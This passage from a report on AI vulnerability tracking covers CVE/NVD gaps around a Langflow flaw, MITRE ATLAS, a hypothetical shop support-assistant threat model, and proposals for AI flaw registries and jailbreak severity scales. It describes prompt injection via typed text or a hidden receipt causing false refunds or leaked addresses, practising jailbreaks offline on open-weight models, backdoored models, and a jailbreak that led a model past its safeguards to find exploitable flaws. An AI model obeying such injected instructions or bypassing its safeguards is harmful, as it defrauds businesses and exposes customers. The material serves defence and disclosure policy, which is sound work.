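Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the security company JFrog, tested this claim in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* by running a public exploit against version 1.8.2, both as a Python package and as a container. The exploit worked on both. The developers then confirmed that the fix was in 1.9.0, which they had not yet released. The researchers recommended using a nightly test build, in which the exploit failed, until 1.9.0 was released.

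Here most of the sources were wrong. They may all have relied on the release notes, so their agreement added little evidence. A team that noticed the conflict could have tested its own copy of Langflow or taken it off the internet until the developers settled the matter.

GitHub's database soon had the right version, but the NVD's data did not. In the copy GCVE held in November, the NVD's machine-readable range still ended before 1.8.2, and CISA's link to the 1.8.2 release was still tagged "patch".

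#### Attackers read the same advisories

When the attacks began, Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub. The attackers apparently wrote their own from the advisory, which gave the address of the vulnerable function and explained how code got into it. Defenders needed the same details to block that address before a working update existed. A vaguer advisory might have delayed the attackers, but it would have left administrators with fewer options.

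ATLAS lists this kind of reading as a technique, Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001). After choosing a target, an adversary looks for published research on attacks against the target's class of model, including ready-made attack code. MITRE rates the technique Demonstrated. It only loosely describes what the Langflow attackers did, because they read about a flaw in ordinary software rather than about a type of model.

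Defenders can do little to detect MITRE's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* technique, because the attacker reads research on public pages outside the victim's network. The copy of the entry in D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, doesn't link to any part of a system that a defender could monitor. But a security team can read the same research first and try the attacks on its own system.

### One support assistant, step by step

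Suppose an online bicycle shop runs a support assistant. Customers type questions on the website, and the assistant can look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. The shop built it from Langflow 1.8.2, an open-weight model that the shop trained further on old support chats, and another company's email tool. The Langflow server is open to the internet. In December 2026, the shop's only security engineer reviews the system.

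She begins with an inventory, because she can't look up a component she doesn't know about. The inventory lists each package and version, the container images, the file hash of the original model and the changes the shop made to that model.

Next she checks the packages for known flaws. Her scanner uses the NVD's version range, so it reports nothing for CVE-2026-33017, but the CVE record lists version 1.8.2 as affected. She then finds several Langflow flaws in the KEV catalogue. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reported one addition in July, CVE-2026-55255. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reported another in August, CVE-2026-9198, which lets an attacker without an account run code on versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

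If she had stopped at the first record, she would have updated to 1.9.0 and left the server open to CVE-2026-9198. Instead, she takes the server off the internet at once and plans to install a release later than 1.10.0. Attackers have had months to get in, so she also replaces every key stored on the server and searches the logs for signs of a break-in.

The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's seven-day wait before installing a new release protects a company from malicious releases like those of the lightning package, but it would also leave a known flaw unpatched for another week. If the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, she skips the wait and checks the new release against OSV before installing it.

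She also looks up the email tool in OSV, which has entries for malicious packages. She finds no entry for it, which is mildly reassuring. If the tool had been postmark-mcp, OSV would have returned a warning, but a CVE search would not. Part of this tool runs on its supplier's server, where the supplier could change it without a new version number, so she limits its access to one message and one address at a time.

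Next she searches CVE for the model's name and, as she expected, finds nothing. AVID has a report of a jailbreak test on the original model, but the shop's further training may have made its copy either more or less resistant. She runs garak, one of the open-source testing tools behind AVID's reports, on that copy and keeps the results to compare with those from later versions.

Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model. In the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), which MITRE rates Realized, an adversary collects public models or data like those the victim uses. Someone could download the model that the shop started from, try thousands of prompts on their own computer, then use the few that worked against the shop, whose monitoring would record only those.

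With the urgent work done, the engineer uses ATLAS to draw up a threat model. She selects the generative and agentic AI techniques that apply to the assistant. A customer could type instructions to the model directly or hide them in an attached receipt. The assistant might then refund an order that never existed or email one customer's address to another. She asks the developers to use ordinary code, which the model cannot override, to check every refund against the order database, and to restrict emails to the address on the order.

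She then tests whether these limits work by imitating the sequences of steps in ATLAS case studies. MITRE's Secure AI project has also prepared scripts that simulate prompt injection against company chatbots and let the tester choose the model. In May, Cunningham and Dotter said a public release of the code was planned, so she also writes a few tests of her own.

The developers use CWE to review the shop's code. They use CWE-1427 to find the places where customers' text enters a prompt, and CWE-1426 to find where the program trusts the model's answer. The general weaknesses in CWE's AI view, such as missing authorisation, are at least as useful. With that one in mind, the developers find that the order search never checks whether an order belongs to the customer who asked about it. They fix the mistake, but it doesn't get a CVE because the shop has never released the code to anyone else.

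Finally, she sets up alerts. Sysdig, which sells detection software, found that its existing rules matched the Langflow attackers' behaviour, such as reading secret files and downloading a script straight into a command shell. The rules didn't mention Langflow or any CVE. Similar alerts on the shop's server could catch an attack through an unreported flaw, although by then the attacker's code would already be running.

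The engineer can automate the searches for flaws and malicious packages and run them daily. Someone has to review the threat model, but only when the shop changes the assistant or a new ATLAS release contains something relevant.

### Gaps in the vulnerability databases

#### Fewer additions by the NVD

The shop's scanner relied on data that NIST adds to CVE records. Since April 2026, NIST has prioritised exploited flaws and flaws in federal or critical software. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the critical categories, which include operating systems, container environments and systems that manage identities and passwords. These categories come from a 2021 executive order, which is older than Langflow and most other tools for building AI agents.

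NIST labels the remaining CVEs "lowest priority" and has moved unfinished records from before March 2026 into a group with no scheduled completion date. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, so users lose a second opinion on the scores vendors give to vulnerabilities in their own products. Users can still request a NIST score by email.

NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. It argues that flaws outside the priority groups generally pose less risk to the system as a whole. That may be true of flaws in a little-used AI tool, but a company that has built its support desk on that tool could still be badly affected.

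Under this policy, NIST is most likely to analyse a flaw in an AI tool outside government and the critical categories if attackers have already exploited it. NIST has analysed Langflow's flaw, but the one in OpsTree's REMS may have to wait, even though a working demonstration of it is public. A company that uses such tools should compare its inventory with OSV and the developers' own advisories, and should not take an empty scanner report as evidence that its tools are safe.

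More enrichment would not have prevented the Langflow error, because NIST's analysts introduced the wrong version range. The new policy may make such errors last longer, because NIST now re-examines a record only if it learns of a change that materially affects its data. The CNA's part of the Langflow record was right from the start and never changed, so it would not have prompted a review.

The cause of all this is the growing number of CVEs. NIST received nearly a third more in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. On the day the policy began, Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

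#### The July 2026 forum

Much of the new volume comes from AI tools that find flaws in software. The CVE Program held its forum on the subject on 30 July 2026, with participants from 70 countries. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of these reports were duplicates, since several people can run similar tools on the same code. Others were false, and some described files or functions that did not exist.

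Participants noted that obviously careless reports were disappearing and that false reports increasingly looked professional. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub made the same point a week later, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). She said most reports had become valid since the spring, but the bad ones took so long to disprove that a developer might find it easier to "fix" the supposed flaw. By early August, GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVEs that year, which Ficorilli believed was a record for any CNA.

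Speakers at the forum disagreed about how worrying the growth is. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a company that analyses vulnerability data, argued that CVE exists to give flaws names, so a longer list partly reflects better reporting by more organisations. Only a small share of CVEs ever needs urgent action, but someone has to read each report to decide whether it is urgent, and participants named this checking as the main bottleneck. Katie Noble, a CVE Board member at Intel, said at the DEF CON conference in August that she did not think the CVE programme could keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said at the Black Hat conference the same week that she was confident it would.

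Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys also argued at the forum that a single flaw often doesn't show the route of an attack, because attackers combine several flaws or exploit one under particular conditions. He called for CVE information to show these chains. Two flaws with modest scores could together give an attacker full control, and a team that ranked them separately might leave both for later.

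ATLAS case studies already record attack chains, such as the nine steps of the one-click attack on OpenClaw. But they cover only a few dozen attacks, and most CVEs will never appear in one. Links between CVE records would help with the rest if the CNAs, who are already short of time, could write them. The forum ended without clear agreement on how far to change the programme.

### Gaps in ATLAS

MITRE can add an attack to ATLAS only if somebody publishes or submits it, and a bank that loses money to a hijacked chatbot may prefer not to disclose it. MITRE has worked on protected or anonymous ways to share incidents, which should help, but an anonymous case gives readers less to check.

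Cunningham and Dotter name 16 contributors to the latest phase of Secure AI, mostly large companies, such as JPMorganChase and Siemens, that can spare staff for the work. A small clinic that uses a diagnostic model has no similar representative.

Monthly releases have shortened the delay between an attack and its appearance in ATLAS. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw came out only six days after the last demonstration it covered, but even that would be too slow for a flaw like Langflow's. ATLAS could still have helped the shop before anyone found the flaw, because its general technique for attacks on public-facing applications was a reason to keep the Langflow server behind a login.

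### Is the work duplicated?

A team that uses several catalogues finds the same flaw in more than one of them, as with OpenClaw's sandbox flaw. The engineer at the bicycle shop could reasonably ask why she should read about it more than once.

A security analyst's software can usually merge copies of the same entry because they share a CVE identifier. The European Union's vulnerability database also uses CVE identifiers, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA denied that it duplicates the CVE programme's work. Duplicate entries take more time to handle when catalogues use separate identifiers, as several security companies did for the lightning attack.

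Some of the extra searching is avoidable. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE Program forum that inconsistent product names and missing identifiers make it hard to tell which products contain a flawed component. She argued that better basic records would reduce the need for supplementary databases. If CNAs supplied complete and accurate version data, the shop could use fewer databases for patching. It would still need ATLAS to plan its tests, because even a perfect CVE record describes only one flaw in one product.

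Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said at the forum that engineers sometimes spend more time debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. When an ordinary package has a tested update, it is often sensible to install the update without reading further. Comparing sources is more useful when no update exists, when the records conflict or when the flaw lies in how the company assembled the system.

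### Evidence from practice

There is little evidence that teams work this way. There appears to be no published survey of how many AI security teams use both a vulnerability database and a matrix, or of whether teams that use both suffer fewer attacks. The poll at the CVE Program forum covered workload and improvements to the programme, and its organisers treated it as a trial. Only 17% of participants gave managing their own organisation's vulnerabilities as their main role, so the poll would have been a poor guide to users' habits even if it had covered them.

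At MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference for ATT&CK users, William Smail and Jared Thornton explained how they plan searches for intruders by linking CVEs to attack techniques and combining the result with what they know about particular attackers. Their talk is direct evidence that analysts use both kinds of catalogue together, though for company networks in general rather than AI specifically.

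The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for threat modelling. It has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". Thoughtworks does not say how many projects this finding is based on or how much ATLAS helps, and it places ATLAS in its "Assess" category, for tools worth exploring, rather than recommending that every team adopt it.

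## Does AI need a vulnerability registry of its own?

The engineer at the bicycle shop found nothing when she searched CVE for her language model, and no other catalogue had a full list of the model's known flaws. Proposed remedies include extending CVE and building a separate scheme for AI flaws. A more modest proposal would leave identifiers unchanged and add better severity scores.

Three imaginary flaws help to compare these proposals:

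- a jailbreak that gets chatbots from four developers to write working attack code
- a poisoned model, which someone has published with a hidden trigger and other people have since trained further
- a bug in an agent framework that lets a stranger run code on the server, as Langflow's did

At present the framework bug would get a CVE record, the poisoned model might get one and the jailbreak probably wouldn't.

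### Extending CVE

Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Johannes Clos of ENISA said he would welcome them as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Cybersecurity Dive reported that by August the programme had made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNAs for flaws that their models find in certain software.

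The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms. The pilot runs for six months, after which the programme will review it and may extend, change or end it. Many of the rules concern quality, because AI companies can find flaws faster than the usual process can handle them. A human has to validate each finding, and the company has to supply reproducible evidence, a CWE type and, where feasible, a fix.

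Other rules limit when the company may assign an identifier. It can't assign one if the product's supplier is already a CNA. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company has to try working with that one. Otherwise it contacts the supplier, who may choose any CNA. If nobody else has published a record after 72 hours, the company can publish one itself, but it will often have reason to wait longer because it should avoid exposing a flaw before users can protect themselves.

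The pilot could help with the framework bug, especially if the framework comes from a small project that has never dealt with CVE. But one rule bars the company from assigning an identifier to a flaw that is exposed only in a set-up the supplier doesn't support. The rule should keep out many trivial findings, but it could also exclude serious bugs. It might have excluded the flaw behind ShadowRay, because Anyscale had told users not to expose Ray to the internet.

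The pilot changes very little for the poisoned model and the jailbreak. It lets more companies assign identifiers, but the general rules still determine what counts as a vulnerability. The company also has to identify the product by a code repository or a download, and a hosted chatbot may have neither. Palo Alto Networks' proposal to bring backdoored models into CVE would help more with the poisoned model than adding CNAs would.

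The programme could change its rules to accept jailbreaks. The model's developer would then often decide first whether to issue a record, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, give two reasons it might refuse. Developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, and a written record of a risk could help someone who later sues for negligence. A Root can overrule a CNA's refusal if the flaw is public, but a responsible finder would keep a dangerous jailbreak secret.

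The programme is also short of capacity. By November, new CVEs in 2026 already far exceeded the 70,135 that Jerry Gamblin had forecast in April for the whole year.

### A separate scheme for AI flaws

Fazelnia and colleagues proposed the most complete break with CVE, an Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database with its own identifiers (AI-CVE), weakness types (AI-CWE) and severity scores. Reviewers would reassess a flaw's severity when the model's behaviour changed. The database would suit the poisoned model best, since the entry would have room for the training data and the root cause. The framework bug might end up with an identifier in each system. The proposal's sample number, 2024-1234, has the same form as a CVE number, so anyone who left off the prefix could confuse the two.

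#### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Other researchers have tried to adapt CVE's process without copying its narrow scope. In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*. According to AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, the idea came from discussions at the first Generative Red Team, an event where participants attack language models. Cattell looked for the fewest changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning.

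The main change is in how a flaw is defined. CVE's broader test concerns violations of a *security* policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition, taken partly from the 2024 proposal, that also covers violations of policies on safety and other undesirable effects. The jailbreak would therefore count as a flaw even if it put nobody's data at risk.

Cattell acknowledged that the process was mostly untested, and the organisers tried parts of it at the second Generative Red Team. Hundreds of people took part in the tests at the DEF CON conference, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

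In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) presented a paper by 34 authors that called for standard flaw reports, protection for researchers and a shared system for coordinating fixes. Myers, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that the team was discussing a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center". The group released a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, in July 2026.

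#### FLARE-AI

To design the tool, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. The number of fields on the forms ranged from seven, for OpenAI's security reports, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on the competitors' models.

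FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs cases involving such material to the proper authorities. It then shows only the relevant fields, six of them compulsory. Other programs can read the resulting report, and the finder chooses who receives it.

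Someone who found the jailbreak could prepare one report for all four developers. A report on the framework bug could go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps vendors coordinate fixes. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff can issue a CVE identifier if the flaw warrants one. Reports from FLARE-AI can therefore lead to CVE entries.

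Whoever finds the poisoned model could alert a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which could take the file down. It is harder to find the versions other people have trained from it. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data for future work.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally or number them, so it is not a registry. The lack of central storage protects finders' privacy and leaves attackers no collection of unfixed flaws to steal. But without shared numbers, the four developers could still fix the same jailbreak under four different names. At release, the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

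#### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle jailbreak reports. It would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a period of secrecy while the developers worked on a fix. It would then pay the finder a reward from a fund supported by the developers and help them publish the work. It would publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

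Their case rests partly on experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks of this kind, but participants have to sign broad confidentiality agreements, and it is unclear whether they could warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks requires no such agreement and lets finders tell other affected companies.

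Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release, so he has inside knowledge of the problem and a professional interest in outside testing. The clearinghouse would suit the jailbreak but would help little with the poisoned model or the framework bug.

#### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Such centres pass warnings between companies in an industry, and this one would serve critical infrastructure, such as power and health care. The plan also encouraged people to share AI vulnerabilities through existing channels, so it was not proposing a rival to CVE. In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks supported the idea but described the centre as still to be established.

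An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) could warn a hospital about the poisoned model without waiting for a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to decide whether the model counts as a product. The bicycle shop might not get a warning, because it is not critical infrastructure.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a separate government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks.

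### Better severity scores

The scale grew out of a dispute over one jailbreak. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and in one case it wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

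Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In its post that day, the company argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
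- *Breadth*: how many different attack tasks it works on
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can obtain it

Anthropic soon published a fuller draft, which IT Brief New Zealand covered on 4 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor adds up the scores for the four criteria to find the level. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. The assessor can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

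The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, to show how a score depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, and gives the jailbreak a high score for capability gain. If a model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it. A registry that used the scale would have to date its scores and review them.

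The scale accounts for unreliable behaviour better than CVSS does. A jailbreak that needs many attempts scores lower for ease of weaponisation, and one that produces many useless answers scores lower for capability gain. But the scale also scores discoverability, which is a problem for any public registry. A secret jailbreak can score zero on that criterion, and publishing its prompts would raise the score to the maximum, which could make the jailbreak more severe.

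#### AIVSS and the rival scales

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, was already working on a broader score, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It had reached version 0.8 by July, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by one of the project's founding members. AIVSS covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as attacks on models, and is meant first to score OWASP's main security risks for AI agents. The other founding members include people from NIST, CISA, MITRE, Microsoft and Anthropic.

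One of the essay's two objections to the jailbreak scale is that companies would control a measure of their own products. The scale emphasises capability gain, which favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute because a jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models can already do scores low. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone else maintain the scale, and Resilient Cyber would prefer OWASP.

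The other objection is that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot. A company would have to adjust for this difference itself, and according to the essay, most probably would not, given their experience with CVSS.

Rival scales already exist. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is also based on CVSS, but one of its measures is the number of models and vendors that a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's "breadth" counts attack tasks instead. A jailbreak that works on ten models but for only one task would score high on 0DIN's measure and low on Anthropic's.

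The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating in November. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These resemble three of Anthropic's criteria, so the Forum may be turning the July draft into a shared standard.

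A score doesn't identify a specific flaw. If two researchers each report a jailbreak rated CJS-3, a developer still has to work out whether they found the same one.

| Proposal | Jailbreak | Poisoned model | Framework bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher CNA pilot | No change | No change | A CVE record, if no other CNA issues one |
| CVE extended to malicious models | No change | A record for the original file | No change |
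| Separate AI database | An identifier | An identifier, with details of the data | Possibly a second identifier |
| FLARE-AI | One report for all four developers | One report for the hosting site and others | A route to CERT/CC and a CVE |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | A common grade and a coordinated fix | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| AI-ISAC | A warning to members | A warning to members | A warning to members |
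| CJS scale | A level from 0 to 4, for cybersecurity only | None | None |
| AIVSS | A score | A score | A score |

### Can a registry number flaws that have no patch?

NVIDIA and others object to numbering flaws that are common to all models and that nobody can fully fix. Apostol Vassilev of NIST strengthened the objection that such flaws can't be fully fixed in June 2026, when he proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. But a developer can still block a particular jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. A registry could list which developers had blocked a particular jailbreak, and when.

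Deciding how many entries to create would be harder. Researchers combined simple public tricks and found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Giving each combination its own number would fill the registry with near-duplicates. CVE treats two flaws as separate if a vendor can fix one without fixing the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, which suggests one number per class. But if one developer blocks the whole class and another blocks only a single variant, CVE's test gives a different answer for each developer.

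A registry could list a jailbreak without publishing the prompts. It could reserve a number while the jailbreak was secret, as CNAs do, then publish the number, the severity and the affected models. Developers would have a common name for the problem, and buyers could compare models. The engineer at the bicycle shop would know that her model was affected, but she couldn't test her copy unless someone gave her the prompts.

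### Would a new registry fragment the system?

Security teams already deal with several names for the same flaw, as happened with the lightning package. A separate AI registry could make this worse. Some experts had a similar worry when the European Union set up its own vulnerability database (EUVD), fearing that the world would end up with competing lists.

Officials and company representatives responded to concerns that another system could replace or compete with CVE at two conferences in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA said he did not expect another model to replace CVE. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft said nobody wanted platforms out of step with each other, but she saw no present risk of two systems emerging. Her colleague Lisa Olson was less sure. She said most regulators still want CVE to be the standard, but the programme has to "rise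 to the moment" or a competitor could take its place.

These reassurances apply to a database that shares CVE's identifiers, as the EUVD does, but not to Fazelnia and colleagues' design, which would number AI flaws separately. A jailbreak registry could follow the EUVD's example by using the CVE number for any flaw that has one and creating its own only for the rest. Some cases would still need both a CVE and a registry entry. When a jailbreak gets the support agent to issue a refund, the missing receipt check could get a CVE and the jailbreak an entry in the new registry. The two entries would need to refer to each other, because the agent's vendor would add the receipt check and the model's developer would block the prompts.
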